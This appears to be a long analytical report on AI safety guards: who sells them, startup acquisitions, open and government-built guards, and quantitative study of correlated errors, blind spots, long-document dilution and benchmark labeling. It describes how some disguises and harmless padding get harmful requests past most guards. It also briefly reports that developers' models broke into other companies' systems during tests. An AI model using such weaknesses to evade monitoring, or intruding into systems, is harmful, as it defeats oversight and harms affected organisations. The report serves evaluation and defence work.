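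That example is his best one, because a developer's guard can't keep a customer's secrets from reaching the developer. Anthropic already has a prompt by the time its classifiers process it, and Canzanese notes that the company stores all prompts to its Fable model for 30 days. A guard on the customer's side can act earlier. If someone types a payment card number into the pharmacy's chatbot, a simple rule that matches sixteen digits in the right format could delete the number before the message leaves the pharmacy's systems. The rule also gives the same result every time, which a language model may not.

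Canzanese adds that people in one company need different rules. He has to read malicious code for his research, while his colleagues in human resources never do. He says it is not unusual for an organisation to use more than 100 models and model versions, each with its own safeguards. When a developer's safeguards block a request, he says, the customer's security team usually has no record to study. An outside guard could apply the customer's rules to every model and log each block. Cisco, which makes network equipment and security software, similarly promises "consistent controls for a multi-model world" from its product AI Defense.

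Netskope and Cisco both sell the outside guards they recommend, and Netskope overstates its case. It describes Amazon Bedrock's guardrails as one-size-fits-all, but Amazon lets customers decide whether to attach a guardrail, and Microsoft lets Azure customers change the thresholds.

People who don't sell guards tend to argue for something narrower. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, want licensed outside experts to judge whether AI developers keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Andrew Freedman runs the organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. They wrote after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, and they point out that the public knew about the break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose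 them. They also write that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit, and that audits became an expected sign of a company's credibility.

Their comparison with auditing is about evaluation, so under their proposal Anthropic could still build and run its own classifiers, as long as somebody else judged the results. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses the same homework metaphor, also to defend outside research.

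The call for separate guards comes largely from companies that sell them. The conflict of interest they describe is real, but deployers need evidence that outside guards work, and pointing out the conflict doesn't provide it.

### What became of the startups

A few years ago, a deployer could buy an outside guard from an independent startup. Larger companies have since bought many of the best-known startups.

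| Startup | Buyer | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Completed September 2024 | Not announced |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Completed 22 July 2025 | $634.5 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | Completed in the last quarter of 2025 | About $190 million in net cash |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced 9 March 2026 | Not disclosed |

Cisco was already an investor in Robust Intelligence when it acquired the startup. Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024) gives 24 September as the date the acquisition was completed, though Cisco gives October on another page. Robust Intelligence had sold what Cisco calls the industry's first "AI Firewall", and its technology is now at the core of Cisco's AI Defense.

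Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, paid $607.4 million in cash for Protect AI, plus $27.1 million in share awards to replace ones the staff already held, according to its annual report (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). It issued another $79.4 million of awards that it counts as pay for future work, which suggests that it wanted to keep the staff as well as the software.

Check Point, another security company, puts the net cash price of Lakera at about $190 million. Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* had reported a much higher estimate. The figures may not cover the same things, since net cash normally leaves out money the startup had in the bank, but the company's own number is safer to use.

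Calcalist describes the purchase as part of a wave of acquisitions, in which SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, Cato Networks bought Aim and Tenable bought Apex. F5 also bought CalypsoAI, and Snyk bought Invariant Labs. Counting Robust Intelligence, all eight AI security startups were sold to companies that sell security or networking products. None was sold to the developer of a leading chatbot model, so the startups remained organisationally independent of those developers.

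The buying continued in 2026. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Portkey, whose software routes companies' requests to AI models. Check Point bought Cyata, which secures AI agents, and two other companies for a total of about $150 million, according to SecurityWeek.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is different because the buyer is an AI developer and the startup makes tests. Promptfoo's software attacks an AI product before launch to find weaknesses, and OpenAI (2026) says more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use it. OpenAI plans to build the software into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms.

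Once the sale closes, anyone who uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's will be relying on a tool owned by one of the companies being compared. OpenAI has promised to keep developing the open-source version, which reduces the risk because users can read and change the tests. Still, customers who chose Promptfoo because it was independent of AI developers will lose that independence through no choice of their own.

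### When a security company owns the guard

A security company's incentives look better than a model developer's in some respects. It earns nothing from DeepSeek's answers, so it has no obvious reason to let a bad one through. It can sell the same guard to customers of every model developer, so it doesn't need to favour any of them. If its guard misses an attack that makes the news, sales of its other products may fall too.

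An outside vendor has a stronger reason to block too much, though, because a long list of blocked attacks helps justify renewing its contract. False alarms hurt the client, such as a pharmacy whose customer asks a reasonable question and is refused. Lakera Guard often flagged harmless prompts in the jailbreak test, which fits this pattern, although the testers defined attacks more narrowly than many security teams do.

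The same company may also sell the test and the guard. Palo Alto Networks' *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025) advertises a platform that combines red teaming (simulated attacks on a customer's AI product) with a guard that runs while the product is in use. An executive at Leidos, a contractor that uses the platform, praises the convenience of "a single vendor" for both. But the vendor profits if its red team finds problems its guard can fix, and has little to gain from finding attacks the guard misses.

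Customers can test the guard themselves, but Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* warns that many lack the expertise to write realistic attacks, so they ask the vendor for advice and end up using the vendor's methods. Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it has a commercial interest in making buyers distrust guard vendors. The warning is still plausible. A pharmacist, for example, could easily write fifty dangerous questions about medicines but would probably struggle to disguise them the way an attacker might.

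Ownership by a large security company can also make a guard harder to replace. Palo Alto Networks finished building Protect AI's technology into its AI security platform, Prisma AIRS, in October 2025. The company says it aims to replace customers' single-purpose products with its platforms. That can save work for a bank with a large security team, but a deployer who later wants a better guard may find that the current one shares settings, logs and a contract with their other security products.

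Using a security company's guard may also mean that a second outside firm handles whatever employees or customers type. A guard needs access to messages to check them, and visibility across a whole company helps to catch attacks. Cisco expected its purchase of Robust Intelligence to give it "unparalleled visibility into all of a customer’s AI traffic". Netskope itself cites a US judge's ruling in February 2026 that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not legally privileged, partly because he had shared them with a third party. Running a guard in the security company's cloud could add another third party, so a deployer with sensitive data has good reason to ask for a version that runs on its own machines.

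Security companies also depend on the big cloud companies. At the end of October 2025, Palo Alto Networks had committed to buy at least $6.38 billion of cloud hosting over the coming years. This commitment covers all its products, of which AI guards are probably a small part. The largest cloud companies sell their own AI models and filters, so a security company may rent computers from a competitor whose model it checks.

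### WildGuard and PolyGuard

Universities and non-profits have fewer of these commercial ties. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, released WildGuard in 2024. The guard checks whether a request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the main model refused. The refusal check helps deployers find chatbots that refuse too many harmless requests.

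Ai2 published both the WildGuard model and its training examples. A group from Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2 then translated those English examples, added real conversations in other languages, and used the result to train PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages. Another team could not have built on a closed guard in this way.

Kang and colleagues tested WildGuard alongside filters from the big companies. They wrote their examples to match real policies in each field, such as banking guidance or bar association rules. These are the F1 scores, in per cent:

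| Field | WildGuard | Llama Guard 4 | Amazon Bedrock | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messaging | 76.0 | 62.1 | 39.1 | 20.2 |
| Finance | 86.5 | 58.5 | 64.1 | 0.0 |
| Law | 76.4 | 56.6 | 46.0 | 0.6 |
| Education | 69.4 | 33.5 | 56.7 | 3.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 80.2 | 83.5 | 80.2 | 3.3 |

WildGuard, a free guard from a non-profit, beat both Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud filters in four of these five fields and tied with Amazon's in the other. The scores for Microsoft's filter, Azure, look very poor, but Microsoft built it for four kinds of harm that don't include insider trading. The smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian beat WildGuard in finance, law, education and cybersecurity.

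PolyGuard did even better in the most recent comparison. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards on English and Chinese prompts, and the larger PolyGuard had the highest F1 score, 91.2%. On the Chinese prompts, it scored 93.2%, while Llama Guard 4 scored 57.4%. However, the correct answers came mostly from a vote among three Chinese companies' models. People intervened only when the models could not quote evidence for their verdict, so the score mainly measures how often a guard agreed with those models.

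Both projects relied on large developers' models. Ai2 adapted a Mistral model to make WildGuard and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label much of the training data. The Carnegie Mellon group started from Qwen and Mistral models and used GPT-4o for labels. If the pharmacy put WildGuard in front of a GPT model, it would have a non-profit's guard, but OpenAI's idea of harm would still have shaped the verdicts. Published training data helps, because another team can relabel the examples and retrain the guard. But that team would have to pay for the relabelling, and the cheapest way to do it is with another large model.

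Maintenance is the bigger worry for anyone using these guards in a product. Wu and colleagues' August 2026 test included a WildGuard the same size as the one Ai2 released two years earlier. It did well on prompts, with an F1 score of 86.4%, but scored only 59.6% on reasoning traces, the working notes that many newer models write before they answer. PolyGuard scored 82.6% on the traces. Few chatbots wrote such notes when Ai2 built WildGuard, so the low score is not a criticism of its design. However, a deployer whose main model now shows its reasoning would need a different guard for that text.

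### Guards from governments

Governments have a reason to build guards when the market serves their citizens badly. In Singapore, for example, many people speak Singlish, which mixes English with words and grammar from Malay, Tamil and Chinese languages. A guard trained on American English can miss a Singlish slur or flag an ordinary phrase as offensive. Singapore has about six million people, so a global AI company has little commercial reason to fix this.

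In 2024 GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, released LionGuard, a guard it had trained on Singlish text. In GovTech's own tests on Singlish text, LionGuard did better than widely used commercial moderation services. A second version followed in 2025, with support for Chinese, Malay and some Tamil.

LionGuard 2 first uses an embedding model to turn text into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. A much smaller classifier then uses those numbers to score the text for each category of harm. GovTech had to train only the small classifier, which takes far less data and computing power than fine-tuning a language model. That makes the method attractive for any language with few labeled examples.

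For the first stage, GovTech used an embedding model from OpenAI. The classifier works only with that model's embeddings, much as Anthropic's probes work only with one version of Claude. If OpenAI withdrew the model, GovTech would have to retrain the classifier on another model's embeddings. Text also has to pass through OpenAI's service before the government's guard can classify it. Building on an open embedding model would remove both problems, though it might make the classifier less accurate.

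Elsewhere, governments seem more willing to pay for tests than for guards. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets for testing guards. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, it is the first such test to include languages other than English. François and colleagues list the scarcity of multilingual tests among the field's main gaps, so GuardBench is useful.

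There is a reasonable case against governments supplying guards. A ministry that supplies a guard decides what counts as harmful speech, and in some countries that would include criticism of the ministry. The risk is small if the guard is open and deployers can ignore it. It grows if the law requires them to use it, because the same organisation then chooses the forbidden subjects and can punish deployers who leave the guard out.

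### What outsiders lack

Outside suppliers can't read the activations of a closed model such as Claude, so the only guard they can add to the developer's own is one that reads text. When the main model is open, whoever hosts it can read the activations, and the host is often not the developer. The pharmacy's chatbot, for example, runs on DeepSeek's published weights, so any company that hosts those weights could train a probe on the activations. An outside guard vendor could do the same if the host cooperated.

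University groups also cannot see misuse across many accounts as developers can, so they rely on public collections of conversations. Security companies have better sources. Cisco says it updates AI Defense with information about new threats from Talos, its research division, which studies attacks on networks as well as on AI.

A security company can also see activity across several developers' models, which no single developer can. Canzanese admits that when one model refuses to help with his security research, he sometimes tries others until he finds one that will. If an employee with worse motives did the same with four companies' models, each developer would see only one or two refused requests from an account it knew little about. A guard on the employer's network would record the attempts on all four models in sequence, under the employee's name.

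An outside guard only works inside organisations that have bought one. Someone who attacks a chatbot from home on a personal account doesn't use an employer's network, so only the developer has a chance of noticing a pattern. Outside guards therefore work better against careless or dishonest employees than against strangers seeking help with a weapon.

Another difficulty, which Freedman and Hadfield concede, is that most specialists in the safety of the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. They expect that to change once outside checking becomes a paid profession, and they name several research groups and security firms that already have much of the skill needed. The startup purchases lend some support to their view, since buyers paid more than $800 million for Protect AI and Lakera alone. Promptfoo's founders, however, are moving from an outside firm to a company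 that builds models.

Outsiders still depend on other organisations for base models, because training one from scratch would cost far more than a university group or a small agency could afford. They can at least choose whose model to build on, and sometimes they can offer deployers a choice too. PolyGuard comes in Qwen and Mistral versions, so a deployer can pick the one that has less in common with its chatbot. Either would do for the pharmacy, since neither Qwen nor Mistral comes from DeepSeek, but a company whose chatbot runs on Qwen would do better to choose the Mistral version.

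## Do guards from different developers make different mistakes?

A deployer who adds a second guard from another developer wants it to catch what the first one misses. If both guards miss the same messages, the deployer pays for two and gets little more protection than one would give.

### What a second guard adds

Suppose two guards each miss 10% of harmful messages, and the deployer's software blocks any message that either guard flags. A harmful message gets through only if both guards miss it. If their errors are independent, both miss 1% of harmful messages (10% of 10%).

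Both guards miss more if their errors correlate. The correlation, r, is 0 for independent errors and 1 for two guards that miss exactly the same messages. If each guard has a miss rate of p, the share that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the share that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this gives

0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055

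Both guards then miss 5.5% of harmful messages, more than five times as many as with independent errors.

| Correlation | Harmful messages both guards miss | Share of the first guard's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The last column equals (1 − p)(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the value of the second guard.

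Two guards together raise fewer false alarms when their errors are correlated. If each guard wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and the errors are independent, at least one guard flags 9.75% of them. With a correlation of 0.5, that falls to about 7.4%, because the guards often flag the same messages. A second guard that behaves very differently from the first catches more harm, but it also annoys more customers with false alarms.

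### How separate teams end up with the same errors

Long before language models, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written independently for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the usual explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone and that people with similar training make similar mistakes on them.

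Ghanem applies this to AI models that write, defend and test software. Under the engineering standard IEEE 1012, a reviewer is independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies could meet all three conditions and still build models with the same blind spots, because they adapted the same base model or trained on the same public data. Ghanem calls the full claim a hypothesis, since nobody has yet measured it across writing, defending and testing.

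Ghanem cites related evidence from an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine leading models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. Ghanem also cites *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025), which found that models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable, even after allowing for chance agreement. If guards follow the same trend, better base models will reduce each guard's misses but also make a second guard less useful for catching the rest.

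In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models fail together. They warn that "organisational labels need not imply behavioural independence", so they compared the models' outputs rather than their developers.

Researchers collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. For each of the 703 possible pairs of models, they measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing the two models' replies together. Replies with similar patterns save more space. They repeated this with the bytes shuffled, to separate patterns in the writing from similarity in which characters the models used.

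They then gave the models ten question-and-answer tests and scored how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer. A score of 0 means no more often than chance, and 1 is the maximum. The pairs with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167, and those with the least similar averaged 0.086. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes.

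The link with writing patterns is fairly weak. After the researchers controlled for meaning and capability, the rank correlation was −0.22, though it was negative on all ten tests. Even the least similar pairs shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

These results don't transfer directly to guards, because the tests covered knowledge and reasoning, and many of the questions had several possible wrong answers. A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" can be wrong in only one way on a given message, so two guards that both err on it always give the same answer. The relevant measure for guards is how often they err on the same message.

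### Overlap among leading supervisors

For ten pairs of supervisors, Waibl and colleagues published how many harmful prompts each caught that the other missed. The number that both missed is one supervisor's total misses minus the prompts that only the other caught.

The larger Qwen3Guard, which ranked first in this test, missed 56 of 1,100 harmful prompts when the researchers counted its middle verdict as harmful. The table shows what each of the next four supervisors would add to it.

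| Second supervisor | Its own misses | Missed by both | Extra prompts caught | Correlation | Its false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 76 | 47 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.3% |
| PolyGuard, Qwen version | 78 | 44 | 12 | 0.65 | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 73 | 33 | 23 | 0.49 | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3B (Mistral) | 77 | 31 | 25 | 0.44 | 1.7% |

If the supervisors' errors were independent, both supervisors in a pair would have missed about four of the same prompts. The actual numbers range from 31 to 47, even though each of the four pairs combines supervisors from different developers.

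The four candidates have nearly the same detection rate, so ranking them by it would not help a deployer choose. But gpt-oss-120b would catch 23 of Qwen3Guard's misses, while Granite Guardian, with the same false-positive rate, would catch only nine. Ministral would catch slightly more than gpt-oss-120b but raise more false alarms. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, so any false alarms from the pair would come from the second supervisor. On 5,000 harmless questions a day, Ministral would raise about 85 false alarms and gpt-oss-120b about 17. These estimates rest on only five wrongly flagged prompts for Ministral and one for gpt-oss-120b.

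The overlap between two supervisors' errors seems to depend more on whether they are specialised guards or generalists than on their base models. The errors of the three specialised guards have correlations of 0.65 to 0.70 with one another. Every pair that includes a generalist has a lower correlation, from 0.26 for Ministral and gpt-oss-120b to 0.61 for gpt-oss-120b and PolyGuard. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard both started from Qwen models, but Qwen3Guard's errors overlap slightly less with PolyGuard's than with those of Granite Guardian, which IBM built on its own model.

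The test of outputs gives similar results. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, the only specialised guards among the five leaders there, have a correlation of 0.71. The other nine pairs range from 0.16 to 0.52, with the highest between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b. Sharing a developer may therefore add some overlap, but GPT-5.2's correlation with Qwen3Guard is almost as high, at 0.48.

Specialised guards may resemble one another because they learn from similar examples. For instance, PolyGuard's developers translated WildGuard's training data. Five leading supervisors are too few to settle whether guards from different developers make different mistakes, and weaker guards' mistakes may overlap less.

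Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian both did worst on hate speech, self-harm, and plagiarism and spam, but this explains little of the overlap in their misses. They would be expected to share four misses if their errors were independent overall, and about seven if their errors were independent within each subject, but they shared 47.

Those prompts may be hard to recognise as harmful, or the label may be questionable. Two of the researchers approved every prompt as clearly harmful, but they did not ask independent reviewers to check. Someone with access to the dataset could learn a lot by reading the 47 prompts.

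### Subjects that several guards miss

Waibl and colleagues also looked for blind spots, which they define as subjects on which a supervisor's detection rate is at least 20 percentage points below its overall rate. They found 30 across the input and output tests, and 19 of them were in two categories.

The first category, which covers plagiarism, fake credentials and spam, had 12 blind spots. Supervisors from seven developers had a blind spot there: Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Lakera and the university groups behind ThinkGuard and X-Guard. The second category, harmful manipulation, had seven blind spots and includes scams, phishing and misinformation. Supervisors from Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA had a blind spot there. The researchers did not score misinformation separately, so the supervisors may handle it better or worse than the rest of the category.

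The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that seven supervisors caught in four categories.

| Supervisor | Manipulation | Plagiarism and spam | Hate speech | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 26 | 21 | 90 | 90 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 38 | 47 | 76 | 87 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 50 | 47 | 42 | 64 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron guard | 61 | 62 | 83 | 89 |
| Granite Guardian | 94 | 83 | 83 | 81 |
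| Qwen3Guard, larger version | 93 | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 82 | 64 | 67 |

Azure's filter missed 74 of the 100 manipulation requests and OpenAI's moderation service missed 62. That is 136 misses on 100 requests, so even without verdicts on individual prompts, we know that at least 36 requests got past both. A deployer who combined these two products, from two of the largest companies in the field, would still miss more than a third of the requests.

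In a better-matched pair, each guard can catch what the other misses. GPT-5.2 is strong on manipulation and weaker on hate speech and self-harm, while Azure's filter is the reverse. Together they would catch at least 82% in each of the four categories, because a pair always catches at least as much as its better member.

Some of the shared blind spots probably come from similar rules. Almost no company launches a guard to stop students plagiarising, and both Azure's four categories and Meta's list leave out manipulation. Adding a second guard with the same omission won't help, even if a different developer made it, so a deployer who cares about a neglected subject needs a guard whose rules include it or one that accepts a written policy.

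A single class of disguise can get most harmful requests past nearly every supervisor. For one such class, 17 of the 19 supervisors that Waibl and colleagues tested caught fewer than half of the harmful requests, and the median was 11.6%. The other two caught at least 90%, but they also flagged at least 88% of harmless requests in the same disguise, because they were responding to the disguise rather than to whether the request inside it was harmful.

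For two other classes of disguise, the median generalist supervisor caught about 90% of the harmful requests, while the median dedicated detector caught about 6%. A deployer with two dedicated detectors could easily miss most of these attacks and might do better to replace one detector with a generalist.

### Long texts separate the guards

Many guards that do well on short messages fail when the harmful part is buried in a long document. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested how quickly this happens as documents get longer. They surrounded short texts with known labels with harmless Wikipedia passages to make documents of 256 to 32,768 words, then ran 13 guard models on them. They ran two of the models in both a strict and a loose mode, giving 15 sets of results.

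On average, the detection rate fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest documents, but the guards declined at very different speeds. These are the percentages of harmful documents that some of them caught:

| Guard | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 84 | 81 | 69 |
| PolyGuard | 92 | 87 | 50 |
| GuardReasoner | 88 | 63 | 45 |
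| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 88 | 80 | 33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56 | 9 | 7 |
| WildGuard | 86 | 14 | 0.1 |

WildGuard and PolyGuard do similarly well on short texts, but at 4,096 words PolyGuard caught 87% of the harmful documents and WildGuard caught only 14%. The two share training examples, so guards with overlapping training data can evidently still fail in very different conditions.

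Chen and colleagues describe two ways guards fail. Most often, the guard calls a harmful document safe. Some guards also stop giving a readable verdict, as WildGuard did on about 40% of the longest documents and one of NVIDIA's three guards in the test did on 36%. The researchers counted unreadable verdicts as errors. A real product that blocks anything without a clear "safe" would stop the harmful documents that got unreadable verdicts, along with many harmless ones.

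These differences help a deployer choose one guard for long documents, but they give less reason to run two. At 32,768 words, gpt-oss-safeguard missed about 31% of documents and Llama Guard 4 missed about 93%, so switching from Llama Guard 4 to gpt-oss-safeguard would cut the miss rate by about 62 percentage points. Adding Llama Guard 4 to gpt-oss-safeguard would lower the miss rate only to about 24%, even if every document Llama Guard 4 caught was one that gpt-oss-safeguard had missed.

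The guards fail at different lengths but for a similar reason. Detection fell from 76% to 25% when Chen and colleagues filled long texts with harmless material, but only from 85% to 68% when they filled them by repeating the harmful passage. The main problem is therefore the small share of harmful text, though length also plays a part. In all six guards that the researchers examined internally, attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level.

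When guards make mistakes for the same reason, one fix can help them all. The researchers split documents into chunks and had the guard check each one, with settings that depended on the document's length. This improved the six guards' average score by 22% across five tests, without retraining. Checking chunks takes more calls to the guard, but adding a second guard would also take extra calls, and that guard would probably suffer from the same dilution.

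### What a guard inherits from an older guard

Some developers start from an existing guard instead of a general-purpose model. NVIDIA made its early Aegis guards by fine-tuning Meta's first Llama Guard. If Aegis kept Llama Guard's weaknesses, a deployer who ran both would gain little from having two developers.

Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested both on four public datasets in *THINKGUARD*. They report F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well a guard ranks harmful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds. All scores are percentages.

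| Dataset | Llama Guard: F1 | Aegis: F1 | Llama Guard: AUPRC | Aegis: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 30.1 | 63.0–66.4 | 45.8 | 84.9–85.9 |
| ToxicChat | 26.0 | 52.6–54.3 | 57.5 | 56.0–59.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 70.0 | 68.4–75.0 | 77.7 | 75.4–78.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 47.9 | 59.1–67.6 | 66.7 | 67.1–70.1 |

The ranges cover the defensive and permissive versions of Aegis. Aegis's F1 score is about twice Llama Guard's on two of the datasets, but their AUPRC scores differ by no more than 3.4 points on three of the four. On ToxicChat, for example, NVIDIA's fine-tuning seems mostly to have changed how readily the guard flags a text, without making it much better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones.

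This fits the idea that much of how Aegis classifies text comes from Llama Guard, although BeaverTails is a clear exception. It isn't proof, because two guards can have the same score and still rank different texts wrongly.

Further training can correct some of the weaknesses a guard inherits from the model it is built on. Wen and colleagues made ThinkGuard by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on labeled examples with explanations written by larger models. ThinkGuard's AUPRC on ToxicChat was 65.3%, up from 55.6% for Llama Guard 3, but its AUPRC on OpenAI's moderation set was slightly lower.

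Chen and colleagues compared the attention heads in six guards with those in the base models the guards were fine-tuned from. Attention heads determine which earlier words a model draws on. The heads that picked out harmful passages in a guard were largely the same ones that did so in its base model, with rank correlations of at least 0.74. Fine-tuning had strengthened these heads without creating new ones.

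Guards from the same model family can still perform very differently. GuardReasoner and Llama Guard 3 are both built on Llama models, but GuardReasoner caught 45% of the longest harmful documents and Llama Guard 3 caught 15%. A deployer therefore has reason to suspect shared errors when guards have related base models, but only testing can confirm them.

### How to measure the overlap

The 24 supervisors in the input test by Waibl and colleagues form 276 pairs, and the published counts cover ten of them. Anyone with verdicts on individual prompts could fill in the rest in four steps:

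1. Run every guard on the same labeled messages, with fixed settings, and save each verdict.
2. For each pair, count the harmful messages that both guards missed, as well as those that only one missed.
3. Divide the first count by the number of harmful messages to get the joint miss rate, m. With miss rates p and q, the correlation is

r = (m − pq) / √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q))

4. Repeat the calculation for false alarms on harmless messages, and for each subject separately.

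For Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, m is 47/1,100 (4.3%), p is 5.1% and q is 6.9%. The formula gives 0.70, as in the table of second supervisors.

This would cost very little: at Waibl and colleagues' batched prices, all ten open guards they ran themselves could classify the 1,400 input prompts for about nine cents of computing time. They have released their test software and grant researchers access to the datasets on request. Finding enough errors to study would be harder. Qwen3Guard missed only seven manipulation requests, far too few for a reliable correlation within that subject, so a useful matrix would need a larger set of difficult messages.

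A deployer can use the same approach on its own messages. Suppose the pharmacy collects 200 dangerous answers, and two guards miss 20 each. If they miss two of the same answers, their errors look independent. If they have 12 misses in common, the correlation is about 0.56, and the second guard catches only eight of the 20 answers the first one missed. The pharmacy might then do better to pay a pharmacist to review uncertain answers than to pay for the second guard.

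The pharmacy should also check whether the guard shares blind spots with the main model. It could use a ratio that Ghanem proposes, which divides the guard's miss rate on the main model's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from other sources. To measure this, the pharmacy could collect dangerous answers that its DeepSeek chatbot wrote and have a pharmacist write others on the same subjects. If the guard missed 20% of the chatbot's answers and 10% of the pharmacist's, the ratio would be 2, meaning that the guard was twice as likely to miss the answers the pharmacy bought it to stop.

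## Who tests the guards, and what the law asks

A deployer who can't test guards on its own messages has to choose one from published scores, which can differ widely for the same guard. In *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), Mistral's researchers give the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard an average F1 score of 84.9% on public text benchmarks. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports 69.1% for Llama Guard 4 in the same comparison. But in the test at Domyn, Harsh and colleagues found that the two guards caught only 24.9% and 33.3% of harmful texts, respectively, while Waibl and colleagues found that they caught 89.0% and 70.4% of harmful requests.

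Some of the gap arises because the Mistral figures are F1 scores and the others are detection rates. Harsh and colleagues also publish F1 scores, and F1 scores for the test by Waibl and colleagues can be calculated from their detection and false-positive rates. Most of the gap remains when all the results are compared by F1 score.

| F1 score | Mistral's test | Domyn's test | BELLS-O, inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
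| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 84.9% | 38.0% | about 94% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 69.1% | 46.8% | about 82% |

The tests also rank the guards differently. Llama Guard 4 scores higher in Domyn's test and lower in the other two. F1 rises with the share of harmful items, which was 79% in BELLS-O and 55% in Domyn's test, but that difference is far too small to explain a drop from 94% to 38%.

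### Another company's classifier as the answer key

Harsh and colleagues merged four public datasets and kept the items that fell into eight categories of harm, from violence to profanity. Of their 79,331 items, 67,521 come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text. The researchers labeled those items using Google's Perspective API, marking a text unsafe if the highest of its seven toxicity scores was above 0.5.

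For 85% of the benchmark, then, the correct answer is whatever Google's classifier said. A guard that disagrees with it loses marks even if a person would side with the guard. The results look very different when split by source:

| Source of the harmful items | Items | gpt-oss-safeguard caught | Llama Guard 4 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 103 | 80.6% | 92.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 83.1% | 92.9% |
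| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 20.2% | 22.0% |

Both guards did well on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which researchers wrote to test whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. But the two supply only 257 of the 43,393 harmful items, so they barely affect the total.

A toxic sentence is not the same as a dangerous request. Llama Guard 4 caught 80.7% of the violent items but only 12.1% of the profane ones, and a guard meant to stop a chatbot from helping with crimes doesn't much need to flag swearing. EthicalEye, a small classifier for toxic language, showed the opposite pattern. It caught 71.5% of the harmful items from RealToxicityPrompts, more than three times as many as Llama Guard 4, but only seven of the 103 from HarmBench.

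The labels may also be a problem. Each text in RealToxicityPrompts has an opening and a continuation, and its label depends on the average of their scores. Harsh and colleagues say they tested the guards on prompts only. If they gave the guards only the openings, some of the labels depend on words the guards never received.

The detection rates also depend on the threshold, which the researchers set at 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, 91% of the benchmark would count as unsafe, and with 0.7, only 24% would. Llama Guard 4's detection rate doubles from 24.9% at 0.3 to 50.0% at 0.7. The comparison between guards depends less on the threshold than the rates do, since Qwen3Guard has the highest detection rate at every threshold the researchers tried.

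ShieldGemma, Google's own guard, had no obvious advantage from Google's labels. It caught 37.9% of the harmful items from RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 80.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

### One word that moves a guard from tenth to first

Qwen3Guard's lead depends on how Harsh and colleagues counted its middle verdict, "Controversial". They counted it as unsafe, which gave the guard a detection rate of 84.0%, the highest of the 14 guards. If they had counted it as safe, the rate would have been 46.8% and the guard would have come tenth.

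| "Controversial" counts as | Detection rate | Precision | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 46.8% | 89.1% | about 7% |
| Unsafe | 84.0% | 68.8% | about 46% |

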